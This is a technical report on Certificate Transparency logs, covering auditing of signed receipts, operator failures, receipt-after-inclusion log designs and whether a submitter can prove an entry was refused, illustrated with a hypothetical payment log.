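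In gossip, browsers pass on the tree heads they have seen. In the version that Treitz and Künnemann modelled, a browser gets an inclusion proof for a certificate and sends the tree head to a monitor. If the operator shows the monitor a version of the log without that entry, the operator cannot produce a consistency proof between the browser's tree head and the monitor's, so the monitor detects the cheating. But from the tree heads alone, the monitor cannot tell which certificate the operator hid, whether it was rogue, or which authority issued it. Detection also depends on browsers asking for inclusion proofs, which no browser in the study does.

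For the wholesaler's log, the insurer should therefore keep the payment records as well as the receipts and tree heads. With tree heads alone, the insurer might prove that the operator showed two versions of the log, but it would not know which payment was missing.

The model assumes that the monitor knows which certificates the website's owner approved and has a secure connection to the log, both of which make the monitor's job easier. Without that connection, an attacker could replay an old answer from an honest operator and make an entry appear to be missing. The model also assumes that a trusted monitor's report of a failed inclusion check is true. A regulator who does not trust the monitor would want the signed evidence that Dowling and colleagues specified.

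An earlier formal study, *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023), seems to contradict these results by stating that a transparency log requires no trust in whoever maintains it. But it describes a system in which browsers accept a certificate only with a proof that it is in the log, while real browsers accept a receipt, which is only a promise. Treitz and Künnemann add that the earlier model did not treat operators and monitors as separate parties that an attacker could corrupt.

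Chrome and Firefox each currently recognise seven operators and require receipts from two. An attacker can choose which two, so any dishonest pair is enough. Without audits, a user's safety depends on trusting at least six of the seven not to collude.

### A monitor that sleeps on a finding

SCT auditing shifts trust from the log operators to the monitor. Treitz and Künnemann found an attack they call "sleeping on it", in which the monitor receives a rogue certificate and does nothing, so the website's owner gets no warning. An outsider cannot tell whether the monitor ignored the certificate or never received it.

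They suggest that the monitor issue receipts as well. When a browser submits a certificate, the monitor returns a signed receipt, and the browser can refuse to continue until it has one. If the website's owner later discovers that someone used a rogue certificate and obtains the monitor's receipt for it, the owner can prove that the monitor knew about it and did not report it. In the model, this is enough to hold authorities, operators and monitors to account even if all three are corrupt.

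Treitz and Künnemann acknowledge that this is a demonstration, not a full proposal. One difficulty is getting the receipt to the right person, because a browser that has just accepted a fake certificate for a bank has no reliable way to contact the real bank. That is the problem certificates were supposed to solve. They think it more realistic for website owners to pose as ordinary users and submit test certificates at random to see whether the monitor reacts. Ordinary browsers would still have to demand receipts, because otherwise the monitor could recognise the tests.

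An insurer could also be tempted not to act if it discovered that E5 was missing, especially if the wholesaler was a valuable customer and no claim had come in yet. If the insurer had signed for the receipt when the wholesaler sent it, a supplier who later lost money could at least show that the insurer could have noticed the omission.

### Why browsers do not simply ask the log

A browser could send the operator a leaf hash, request an inclusion proof and check it in a fraction of a second. But each certificate belongs to a particular website or group of websites, so over time the operator would learn much of the user's browsing history. Meiklejohn and five colleagues at Google compared the proposals for avoiding this. They split the problem into finding out whether an entry is in the log and reporting it if it is not.

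The browser could avoid asking anyone by keeping its own copy of the log. In 2022, a list of hashes for the active logs would have taken 185.6 gigabytes, too much for a phone.

The browser could also send its query through a proxy, so that the operator sees the query but not who sent it. This works if the proxy and the operator do not share their data. Google would be an awkward proxy for Chrome because it also operates logs. In 2015, Google proposed using the browser's DNS resolver, the server that looks up websites' numerical addresses and so already receives their names. But audits happen after visits, so someone who visits a site at home and then takes the laptop to work might reveal the visit to the employer's resolver. Browsers also look up the addresses of links that the user never clicks, so an audit would reveal to the resolver which sites the user had actually visited. Google gave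 up the experiment.

A browser could hide which certificate it is checking by asking about 1,000 neighbouring entries at once. But most certificates are in at least two logs. If the two operators compare the ranges the browser requested, they may find only a few certificates in both.

Private information retrieval offers much stronger protection. It lets someone fetch an item from a database without revealing which one. A simple version uses two servers with identical copies and an operation called XOR, which combines pieces of data in such a way that combining the same piece twice cancels it out. Suppose a browser wants item 3 of 4:

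1. It picks a random set of items, say 1 and 4, and asks server A for the XOR of that set.
2. It adds item 3 to the set (or removes it, if it was already there) and asks server B for the XOR of items 1, 3 and 4.
3. It combines the two answers. Items 1 and 4 cancel out, leaving item 3.

Each server sees only a random set. They could work out that the browser wanted item 3 only by comparing notes.

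Researchers have made such schemes fairly fast. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that one by Kales, Omolola and Ramacher needs about a second of server time and 6 kilobytes of data per query for a log of 268 million certificates. An older scheme needs 3.5 seconds and 625 kilobytes. Those amounts of time and data are acceptable for a check that can run in the background, but other obstacles remain. Two organisations that do not collude have to keep identical copies of a large, constantly growing log. The browser also has to know the entry's position, which an ordinary receipt does not include.

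The last obstacle is that an inclusion proof can identify the certificate. The proof leads to a particular tree head, and the browser then needs a consistency proof linking that tree head to one it already trusts. A dishonest operator could create a different tree head for each certificate, so the browser would reveal the certificate by asking about its tree head. Even honest operators can cause this problem by signing tree heads very often. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the logs in November 2021 and found that two of Google's produced about three new tree heads a minute in their quietest parts and at least one a second in their busiest. In the logs for certificates expiring in 2023, which were still quiet, the median number of new entries between sampled tree heads was under two.

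### Reporting a missing entry

A browser that finds an entry missing has to tell someone, which could expose the user again. It would naturally send the receipt to the browser's maker, who would then learn which site the user visited. Eskandarian, Messeri, Bonneau and colleagues recognised this problem early, in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017).

Their solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The browser proves that it has a valid receipt whose timestamp falls between those of two neighbouring entries in the log, so the promised entry cannot be there. This works only if the entries are in time order, which the protocol does not guarantee. Producing the proof takes a laptop more than five seconds, which is acceptable for something so rare. Meiklejohn and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the auditor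 learns the operator dropped something but not what. If ten browsers send proofs, the auditor cannot tell whether the operator dropped one entry or ten. Past decisions to remove a log from Chrome involved long discussions of exactly what went wrong, and an anonymous proof would give the participants few details to discuss.

In another proposal, the browser returns the receipts to the website on a later visit, and the website passes them to an auditor. The website already knows about the visit, so the user loses no privacy. If an attacker was impersonating the site on the first visit, the real site eventually receives the evidence. But websites have to install software for this, and a survey found it on at most 0.015% of domains.

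Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals handled both private questions and private reports well. Many researchers had worked on private questions but few on private reports, and a system that combines the two is only as private as the weaker one.

### What has changed since 2022

Chrome's 20-bit lookup is the main privacy measure in use. There are about a million possible 20-bit prefixes. If Google's list holds 5.8 billion entries, the number in the active logs in 2022, each prefix matches about 5,500 of them, but Lehmkuhl pointed out that most are for websites that hardly anyone visits. In one study, over 95% of page loads went to the million most popular domains. On average, a popular site shares its prefix with about one other popular site, so Google could usually narrow the visit down to two likely candidates.

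DeBlasio agreed that the Chrome team had overlooked this. He still considered the loss of privacy small because Chrome makes so few lookups and sends little with them beyond the user's IP address. But he said the flaw would prevent Google from raising the sampling rate under the current design. So the weak privacy protection also limits how many broken promises the audits can catch.

Lehmkuhl suggested using private information retrieval and varying the audit rate by site popularity. Chrome could audit the least-visited 5% of traffic at 1 in 2,500 and the rest at 1 in 10,000, which would quadruple the coverage of obscure sites with about 15% more audits. Alternatively, it could audit popular sites far more often, since a database of popular sites is small and takes little computation to search privately. Heimberger, in *SCT Auditing*, a presentation of research at the internet company Cloudflare,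 notes that a newer type of log puts the entry's position in the receipt, which removes one of the old obstacles. *Certificate Transparency (CT) using NewtonPIR*, a forum post, proposes another retrieval scheme. The browsers that Treitz and Künnemann examined in 2026 had adopted none of this.

If an insurer auditing payment records asks the operator about E5, the operator learns which payment is under investigation and may warn the wholesaler. But the insurer, unlike a phone, can keep a copy of the log. The leaf hashes for a million payments take up only 32 megabytes, so the insurer can download them all after each deadline and search for E5 without telling anyone what it is looking for.

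## How have logs broken their promises, and would a receipt issued after inclusion prevent it?

Operators of certificate logs have broken their promises many times, mostly because entries got stuck or lost after the receipt was issued but before they reached the log. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the log monitoring service Cert Spotter, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He counts incidents, so a single failure can involve two or three logs.

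| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with receipts never entered the log | 6 | 6 |
| Entries missed the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was out of service for days | 5 | 3 |
| Tree heads contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| The log's private key was no longer secure | 1 | 1 |

Eleven of the 23 failures were broken promises about entries. Logs survived all five missed deadlines, but no log that dropped entries survived. An operator can work through a backlog, but if its systems have lost an entry, it may no longer have a copy to add.

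Ayer's main explanation is asynchronous merging, his term for software signing receipts immediately and adding the entries later. He blames it for six failures and suspects it in four more whose cause is unknown. Those ten include all five missed deadlines and five of the six failures with dropped entries. A corrupted database caused the other dropped-entry failure, in 2024.

Databases, which are slow to repair, caused six failures in all. One outage in 2023 took three logs out of service for weeks. Ayer attributes two failures to configuration mistakes and two to cosmic rays, radiation that can flip a bit in a computer's memory. The last three came from manual administration, an operator with too few resources and a security compromise.

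### Three overloaded operators

Google's Aviator log missed its deadline on 16 October 2016. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016), the company's report, says the delay between receipt and inclusion had risen from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours over three days. Some high-volume submitters had sent certificates faster than the software could add them, and its protection against flooding did not switch on in time. Five consecutive tree heads included a total of about 182,500 entries that were already overdue.

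Google's own monitoring revealed the problem the same day. About two hours after the first late tree head, engineers stopped accepting submissions so that the software could catch up on the entries Google had already promised to add. For an hour they rejected preliminary certificates, which authorities submit to get their receipts, and for almost five hours they rejected finished certificates, which anyone can submit. They did not announce this.

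The Chrome team had to decide what to do about Aviator, a log that another team at Google ran. Ryan Sleevi pointed out that the breach gave anyone hiding a bad certificate only 2.2 extra hours. Tom Ritter thought a warning was enough for an operator that fell behind and caught up, but not for one whose bug kept entries out of the log until somebody noticed. Brian Smith wanted Chrome to drop Aviator, partly to find out whether the system could cope with losing a Google log. Matt Palmer, who was trying to raise money for independent logs, said leniency would make that harder because potential backers already told him that Certificate Transparency was "just a Google thing".

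Ben Laurie, one of the protocol's designers, thought the policy was impossible to follow. An operator flooded with valid certificates has to fall behind or reject some, and he read the policy as forbidding both. Sleevi replied that operators could reject submissions as long as the log was available 99% of the time.

Google's log team agreed to close Aviator to new entries, and Chrome did not disqualify it (Sleevi, 2016, *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*). *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown* (Sleevi, 2016) set the closure for 1 December. Existing receipts remained valid, but if a certificate with an Aviator receipt was found to be missing from the final tree, Chrome would treat that like a split view and disqualify the log immediately.

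Eight years later, Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log fell behind in much the same way. *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* (Ayer, 2024) gives the example of an entry timestamped 11:51:50 UTC on 20 October 2024. Sectigo signed the tree head for it at 15:48:44 the next day, almost 28 hours later. An entry in a certificate log includes the same timestamp as its receipt, so a monitor can spot a late entry without the receipt once the operator has added it.

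Ayer's monitor had first observed the breach, when the delay was around 26 hours, about 18 hours before he wrote to Chrome's policy mailing list. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team replied within seven minutes that Chrome's receipt audits and its other monitoring had also detected it. Sectigo was recording the relevant measurements but had no effective alert, so it first learned of the problem from Ayer's message. About an hour later, it blocked new submissions. The log reopened some 39 hours after that with more computing resources, but its database was still performing poorly. By 31 October the delay had risen again to 13.5 hours, and DeBlasio warned that the log could miss its deadline again within days.

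DigiCert took longer to respond when its logs fell behind in March 2025. According to its account in the thread that Blevins started, Google emailed at 22:36 UTC on 17 March to report missed deadlines. The operations team learned of the email 19 hours later and at first found no major problem. Over the following week, the software for two logs, Wyvern 2025h1 and Sphinx 2025h1, crashed repeatedly, and engineers kept restarting it. Someone was submitting finished certificates in bulk, at about 12 times the earlier rate for Wyvern and nine times for Sphinx, and DigiCert had no rate limit on these submissions. The logs stopped accepting public certificates on 27 March, ten days after Google's email.

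On 31 March, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reported that Chrome's audits were still finding a significant number of certificates that had valid receipts but were not yet in the logs. Chrome retired both logs effective 14 April. Unlike Sabre's late entries, the missing entries were invisible to monitors, and Chrome could detect them only because it had the receipts.

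DigiCert also lost a third log, Nessie 2025. Its engineers found entries in the database that had not been added to the tree after several days. Alerts had been going off since 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership, and recommended retiring the log.

Website visitors would not normally notice any of this. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that a certificate needs receipts from several logs, but only one of those logs must still be in good standing when the browser checks. The wholesaler's log has no other logs to back it up, so if its operator lost everyone's trust, the receipts for thousands of payments would all lose their value.

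The older type of log was still causing trouble in 2026. *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) describes how a damaged database index stopped Sectigo's Elephant 2026h1 log from delivering a block of 256 entries. The log still contained the entries, so it had not broken its promise. The first error came on 30 March, a monitor's operator reported the problem on 1 April, and Sectigo finished rebuilding the index the next day. Sectigo suspected that an outage six days before the first error had caused the damage. Nobody had requested the block in between, so the entries may have been unreadable all that time. The new index also showed signs of corruption by 13 April, and Sectigo moved the log to another machine.

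### Has an operator ever done it on purpose?

None of the causes in Ayer's tally is deliberate omission. Only the security compromise suggests an attacker, and the operator was its victim.

However, the tally cannot rule out deliberate omission. Four of the failures in it have no known cause, and it covers only failures that somebody found. *and thats a wrap*, transparency.dev's report on the conference where Ayer discussed the failures, says he detected them as a monitor. Chrome's audits began only in 2021 and would probably miss a single dropped certificate, so the tally might look the same if a few operators had each quietly dropped one entry over the years.

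Google also tests logs directly. It asks operators to accept certificates from a special authority that it uses to monitor merge delays. This is a good way to detect a general backlog, because Google has the receipts for its own test entries. But a dishonest operator could recognise the test entries and add them promptly while dropping others.

Even when someone finds that an entry is missing, the evidence does not show whether the omission was deliberate. Suppose the wholesaler's operator drops E5 to protect its client and then claims that the database lost it. The insurer has the receipt, a tree head signed after the deadline and a full list without E5. It would have the same evidence if the database really had lost the entry. The operator's internal records might settle the question, but the operator controls them and writes the incident report.

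An outage would also make a deliberate omission harder to notice. One more overdue entry would not have stood out among the 182,500 at Aviator. In his Aviator decision, Sleevi wrote that Chrome limits downtime partly because operators could use it to hide mistakes. An operator could drop the neighbouring entries along with the one it wants to hide, because a single missing payment that embarrasses a paying client should raise more suspicion than a block of a thousand unrelated ones.

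Contradictory tree heads are just as ambiguous. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), Venafi linked its log's conflicting tree heads to an outage at S3, Amazon's storage service. An operator that deliberately showed two versions of its log would leave the same kind of evidence and could offer the same explanation.

Occasionally the damage suggests an accident. In June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65.6 million entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and computed a root hash that did not match the signed tree head. Ayer traced the mismatch to one entry and, by trying each bit in turn, found that flipping a single bit of its hash produced the hash in the tree. An operator trying to replace a certificate would have needed the hash of a different certificate, but nobody can feasibly find a certificate that matches the hash in the tree. DigiCert could not repair the log for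 the same reason, so it closed the log to new entries.

Since motives are hard to prove, it makes sense to judge operators mainly by the breach and its consequences, as Chrome does. The insurer's contract with the operator could impose a penalty for any missing entry that has a receipt, whatever the reason. This would be hard on honest operators with faulty equipment, and several people in the Aviator discussion feared that zero tolerance would discourage organisations from running logs. A paid operator could at least set its fees to cover the risk of a penalty.

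### Signing the receipt last

During the Aviator discussion, Gervase Markham of Mozilla proposed separating a submission from its receipt. A submitter would send a certificate, learn roughly how long to wait, and come back later for the receipt. The operator's deadline would start only when it signed the receipt, so a flood of submissions would lengthen the queue without making the operator break a promise.

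Newer log software takes a simpler approach and keeps the submitter waiting for about a second. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, introduced a design developed with Let's Encrypt. If the wholesaler's log used it, E5 would go through these steps:

1. The wholesaler sends E5. The software keeps the connection open and does not answer yet.
2. Once a second, the software collects all the waiting entries, gives each one a position and computes the new root.
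3. It stores the entries and the signed tree head.
4. It signs a receipt that includes E5's position and sends it to the wholesaler.

The wait for a receipt averages about 0.7 seconds and is at most 1.5. If the system crashes before it has stored the entry, the wholesaler gets an error message instead of a receipt, so the operator has made no promise. Submitters also cannot build up a backlog of promises, because the operator issues each receipt only after the entry is in the log. At Aviator, the high-volume submitters would have had delays and errors, but no receipts would have become overdue.

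Chrome has accepted applications from logs with this kind of interface, the static-ct-api, since April 2025. Google still sets a deadline for these logs, a maximum merge delay of one minute. In the invented case of the stolen customer files, the attacker would get about 22,000 files before the monitor stopped the agent, compared with 2.9 million under a 24-hour deadline.

Let's Encrypt has moved entirely to the new static design. Aas considered the slightly longer wait worthwhile because it avoids one of the more common failures. By January 2026, its older logs no longer accepted entries, and *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) gave the end of February as the earliest date for shutting down the last of them. Cloudflare was still running both kinds. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) announced five new static logs and one of the older type.

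Ayer estimates that his three design recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. They are to store the tree head before returning a receipt, to keep the data in simple files instead of a database, and to use software that tolerates configuration mistakes. The range fits his list of causes. Asynchronous merging and databases caused six failures each, which makes 12, and adding the four unexplained failures and two configuration mistakes gives 18. By that count, storing the tree head before returning the receipt would by itself have prevented six to ten failures.

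Two simple configuration mistakes produced contradictory tree heads. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to the storage of a live one. Sunlight guards against this by keeping the latest tree head in a separate place. Before replacing the stored tree head, the software checks that it still matches the one it started from, and stops if another copy of the program has changed it. But an operator who wants to show two versions of the log can bypass the check.

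The new software has also had faults. Four days after the launch, Ayer reported that at least ten Sunlight logs had signed the wrong root for an empty tree. Browsers did not yet rely on these early logs.

Valsorda also accepts that a log will sometimes be unavailable to submitters, since each one runs on a single machine. Laurie, who liked the design overall, thought certificates should probably carry more receipts to compensate. He also worried that many logs could fail together if they depended on the same storage provider. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt agreed that this was a real concern but said it wasn't new, because the logs that Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and TrustAsia were then running all appeared to use Amazon's cloud. Valsorda replied that certificate authorities could submit to another log during a short outage, and that the new design didn't increase the risk of the kind of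 failure that gets a log removed from browsers.

Signing the receipt last therefore leads to fewer broken promises but somewhat more refusals. That is a good trade for certificates. After the DigiCert failures, Devon O'Brien of the Chrome team advised operators to stop accepting entries as soon as they expect to miss a deadline, because a temporary closure does much less harm than other kinds of failure. But if the wholesaler's only log is down for an hour, that hour's payments will be missing unless the wholesaler saves the records and submits them later. A wholesaler that wants to omit E5 can blame the outage.

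### What a dishonest operator can still do

A receipt from one of these logs is only a signed statement, and the signature looks the same whether or not the operator waited for the entry to be added. Joe DeBlasio, in *sunlight*, asked for the specification to require waiting explicitly, after people realised that software could work out an entry's future position and put it in a receipt without having added the entry. Operators of TesseraCT, another log program, can also switch off the component that waits for publication, though Ayer advises against it. Adding the entry before issuing the receipt protects an honest operator from faults in its own equipment, but a dishonest operator can change the software and sign whatever it likes.

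However, a false receipt is much easier to prove false if it gives a position. Suppose the receipt puts E5 in fifth place, but the operator drops E5 and puts E6 there. The insurer looks up the fifth entry and finds E6. To convince a regulator, the insurer needs E5 and its receipt, the tree head for five entries, and the hashes L6 and R4. The regulator computes H(0x01 || R4 || L6), gets the signed root and knows that the fifth entry is not E5. This short inclusion proof for the wrong entry is enough even in a log with a billion entries, whereas with an ordinary promise receipt the insurer would have had to search and hand over a full list.

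The wholesaler could also require an inclusion proof for E5 and the matching tree head along with the receipt. Rekor v2, which the Sigstore project uses to log software signatures, returns an inclusion proof for each new entry. Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed format for website certificates, would include one in each certificate. If the proof is valid, the operator has signed a tree that contains E5. The operator can then hide E5 from the insurer only by creating a split view, in which the insurer sees a different tree.

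| Form of omission | Honest operator with a fault | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Somewhat more common, because overload and crashes now cause errors before any receipt exists | As easy as before |
| Delay after a receipt | Normally none | Still possible, but a breach after one minute instead of 24 hours |
| Dropped entry | Rare, since the system would have to lose an entry it had already stored | Still possible with a false receipt, but a short proof exposes it |
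| Split view | Less likely if the software checks the last tree head before signing | As easy as before |
| Withheld contents | Still possible if the storage fails | As easy as before |

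## Can a submitter prove that an entry was refused?

A submitter cannot prove a refusal without help from the operator or a third party. This matters more with newer logs, which sign a receipt only after adding the entry, so a dishonest operator can refuse an entry before signing anything that would contradict the refusal.

Suppose the wholesaler complains to a regulator that the operator ignored E5. It brings a copy of the record and a note of when it sent it. The regulator has to consider at least three possibilities:

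1. The wholesaler sent E5, and the operator received it and ignored it.
2. The wholesaler sent E5, and the network lost it.
3. The wholesaler never sent E5 and is now blaming the operator.

In all three cases the operator signed the same tree heads over the same entries. The rest of the evidence comes from the wholesaler, which could produce the same copy and note each time. Any test that finds the operator at fault in the first case would therefore also find an honest operator at fault in the other two.

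### Proof and suspicion

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) builds this distinction into a general system for catching computers that break a protocol. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and other computers check that log against the protocol.

One example is a server with ten units of storage to lend. If it grants eight units to one client and five to another at the same time, the two signed grants prove that it broke the rules. If it never answers a request, the client can't prove a violation, because the request or the reply may only be delayed.

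PeerReview therefore has two kinds of finding. Computers expose another computer when they have proof that it misbehaved. They suspect it when it has not acknowledged a message, and withdraw the suspicion once it does. Honest computers never expose an honest computer, but they also cannot expose one that ignores some messages and never sends a wrong one. An operator that silently refuses E5 behaves this way, so it cannot be exposed, but an auditor can expose an operator that drops an entry after signing a receipt for it.

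### Why a better protocol does not solve it

The wholesaler might ask for a signed acknowledgement that E5 has arrived, separate from any promise to add it. It would then be trading E5 for a signature, and each side would want to be sure of getting its half. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set out a proof from 1980, by Even and Yacobi, that two parties who distrust each other cannot solve it alone:

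1. Suppose a protocol exists that always leaves both parties with what they wanted, or neither, without a third party. The parties, A and B, send messages back and forth in rounds.
2. The protocol has to end, so there is some round n in which A first has enough information to obtain B's item. After round n − 1, A did not have enough.
3. B distrusts A, so B takes part in round n only if it already obtained A's item in an earlier round.
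4. After that earlier round, B has A's item and A does not have B's. If B stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the first step.

If the wholesaler sends E5 first, the operator can read it and then decide not to sign. If the operator signs first, it acknowledges a record it has not received, and the wholesaler can keep the record back and accuse the operator of losing it.

A better network would not remove the problem. *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* (Garret, 2016) argues this for the case of perfectly reliable communication. Suppose one action by A commits both A and B to a contract at the same moment. Just before that action, A can bind B whenever it likes, so B is in effect already committed while A is still free. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, unless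 there is an identified party that everyone trusts in advance.

*Two Party Fair Exchange*, however, describes a scheme that achieves a form of strong fairness without a third party. Even a perfectly fair protocol would not prove a refusal, because fairness allows both sides to end up with nothing. An operator could decline the exchange from the start, and the regulator would again have only the wholesaler's word that it had offered E5. A third party helps here mainly because it can confirm what the wholesaler sent.

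### Refusals that follow the rules

Even if the wholesaler could prove that the operator refused E5, it would still have to show that the operator had no right to do so, because operators can legitimately refuse entries for many reasons.

A certificate log publishes a list of root certificates, the top-level certificates of the authorities it recognises, and accepts only certificates that trace back to one of them. These lists differ a great deal. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020), in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*, compared 57 logs in October 2019. Cloudflare's main logs accepted 576 roots. Google's Icarus log accepted three, although Chrome and Apple both trusted it. Every log lacked at least one root that Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla trusted, except for a Sectigo log that neither Google nor Apple had approved.

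Some of these gaps were probably oversights. Apple required logs to accept every root in its own list, but none of the Google or DigiCert logs that Apple trusted did so. Cloudflare expanded its list in May 2019 after an email from a certificate authority. An operator that left out a root on purpose could easily claim that the omission was an oversight too. It could also remove a root briefly and then restore it. Operators had to announce changes in Google's bug tracker, but Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that these posts were not a tamper-proof history, so they took their own snapshots every hour.

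Other gaps are deliberate, and the operator can give good reasons for them. Google (2016) explained that it could not easily admit authorities that browsers had stopped trusting, or new ones they did not trust yet. It was unsure how these authorities would handle revocation and worried about attacks in which one authority vouches for another's certificates. Google thought the public should still be able to see what these authorities issued, so it set up a separate log for them that Chrome would not trust.

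The Russian state root could raise the same issue. Böck's *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* reports that in 2022 certificate authorities including DigiCert and Sectigo revoked Russian organisations' certificates or refused to issue new ones, and the Russian government responded by creating its own authority. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) reports that seven Russian banks had moved to its certificates by early August 2026. No major browser trusts the root, so the digital ministry asks people to install it by hand. Once they do, their browsers will accept certificates from the state authority for any website, including Gmail. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) notes that Yandex Browser has the root certificate built in.

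Suppose someone in Moscow finds a ministry certificate for Gmail and submits it to a log that does not list the ministry's root. The operator would reject it under a published rule, even though the public would badly want to know about it. None of these reports describes a log refusing a ministry certificate. DigiCert and Sectigo also run logs, and if either left out the ministry's root, nobody could tell from its list of accepted roots whether the reason was browser policy, sanctions or a government's private request.

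Different programmes can also expect different lists of authorities. Yandex asks the logs it approves to include the authorities that its browser trusts, and it says the browser fully trusts the Russian national authority.

An operator can also blame rate limits or downtime for a refusal, and neither excuse requires a list. Korzhitskii and Carlsson sometimes had test submissions rejected by a DigiCert log because of its rate limits. Chrome requires a log to be available 99% of the time, which allows 87.6 hours of downtime a year. An operator needs only a few minutes to turn away one payment, but it needs a new excuse each time the wholesaler tries again.

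Haeberlen and colleagues discuss this kind of loophole as the difference between the letter and the spirit of a protocol. Members of a storage-sharing system can expose someone who contributes nothing only if the protocol sets a minimum contribution. Similarly, a rule that lets an operator reject entries "when overloaded" is nearly impossible to break. It would be much easier to check a rule that requires the operator to accept up to 100 entries a minute from each client, although the client would still need evidence of what it had sent.

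### What SCITT requires when an operator says no

Emirdag's proposal for agent records builds on SCITT, a general design that calls the operator's rules for accepting entries a registration policy. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, requires the operator to record this policy in the log itself, together with the list of signers it trusts, and to apply the most recently recorded version. For every entry it adds, the operator must also give auditors enough information to repeat the checks.

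These rules make it harder to change the policy unnoticed. Suppose the operator records a ban on payments above $50,000 at 08:55, refuses E5 at 09:00 and lifts the ban at 09:05. A monitor would see both changes. But the operator writes the policy and may change it at any time, so it could have included a vague exception from the beginning.

The requirement to let auditors repeat the checks covers only entries that the operator adds. RFC 9943 does not require the operator to answer a submission it rejects, or to record or sign the rejection. Its security section warns that issuers may submit only some of their statements, and advises readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A software supplier therefore has a reason to complain about a refusal, as a certificate authority does.

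The companion interface draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, May 2026), requires an error message when the operator cannot process a request. If the policy excludes an entry, the suggested message is titled "Rejected" and explains that the current registration policy does not accept the statement. The operator may send a different valid error, and the draft does not define a signature for any of these errors.

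| Reply to the submission of E5 | Possible innocent reason | What the wholesaler can show a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | The network lost the message | Its own note |
| Server error | A temporary fault | An unsigned message |
| "Too Many Requests" | The wholesaler exceeded a rate limit | An unsigned message |
| "Rejected" | The policy excludes E5 | An unsigned message, and the policy from the log |
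| "Registration is running", later "Operation Not Found" | The registration failed | Two unsigned messages |

In the last row, the operator has not signed a promise, although the case resembles a broken one. The draft allows the temporary address for checking on a registration to stop working after a reasonable delay.

The encryption on the connection doesn't let the wholesaler prove the refusal to others either. It assures the wholesaler that a reply came from the operator's server, but both ends hold the keys that protect the messages, so the wholesaler could have written the reply itself.

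Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in the interface draft that an attack that deletes a message before registration looks the same as an outage or interference with the connection. They advise submitters to check that they have a receipt for each entry. An honest wholesaler can find out this way that E5 is missing, but can't use the missing receipt to prove that the operator is responsible. They also advise that client software treat server errors as temporary, wait longer between attempts and limit the number of retries. Software that follows this advice will eventually give up on E5 unless a person steps in.

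### Five refusals among 10,000

A pattern of refusals can be suspicious even if no single refusal is. Suppose the log receives 10,000 submissions a day and an average of 1%, or 100, fail for ordinary reasons, as the operator's contract allows. If the operator refuses five more on purpose, the total is 105.

Nobody would notice this in the total. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so an honest operator would have 105 or more failures on roughly one day in three.

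But suppose the five refusals all concern one freight company, which sent only five records that day. The chance that all five failed by accident is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. Even if the log had 2,000 clients of this size, such an accident would happen to one of them only about once in five million days.

Five failures are much less surprising for a company that submits more records. If it sends 100 in a day, the chance that at least five fail is about one in 290. Among 100 such companies, one would have a day that bad about every three days.

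The contents of the refused records might still show that the operator chose which ones to refuse. If the company made exactly five payments to one account and all five records failed, the odds of that happening by chance are again one in ten billion. That figure holds only if someone had a reason to look at that account before seeing the failures, because people who search a list of failures for a common feature can usually find one.

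Repeated attempts can produce similar evidence about a single entry. If the wholesaler resubmits E5 once a day and fails five days in a row while its other records go through, the failures are very unlikely to be accidental. The wholesaler would first have to rule out a fault in E5 itself, because a badly formatted record will fail every time.

All these odds assume independent failures, but outages violate that assumption. A 14.4-minute outage lasts 1% of a day. If the freight company sends its five records in one batch at a random time that day, the outage affects all of them or none. The chance of losing all five is then 1%, which is 100 million times the chance if the failures were independent.

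Submission times can help distinguish the two explanations, because in a real outage other companies' records fail in the same minutes. But the operator could stage an outage. At this volume, refusing everyone for 14.4 minutes would affect about 100 submissions, and the operator would stay within its 1% allowance if nothing else failed that day.

Someone also has to keep the tally, recording each attempt's submitter, time and outcome. The operator has the most complete information but is the suspect, and each submitter knows only about its own attempts. An insurer that covers many of the log's clients could collect their reports, or a regulator could require them. Either could check reported successes against the log but would have only the submitters' word for the failures, and a client with a grudge could invent some. A client that wanted its payments kept out of the log would not report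 them at all.

Even reliable figures would not prove misconduct. One in ten billion is the probability of the failures if they were independent accidents, not the probability that the operator is innocent. A misconfigured rate limit could also block one client and nobody else.

### Submitting through a witness

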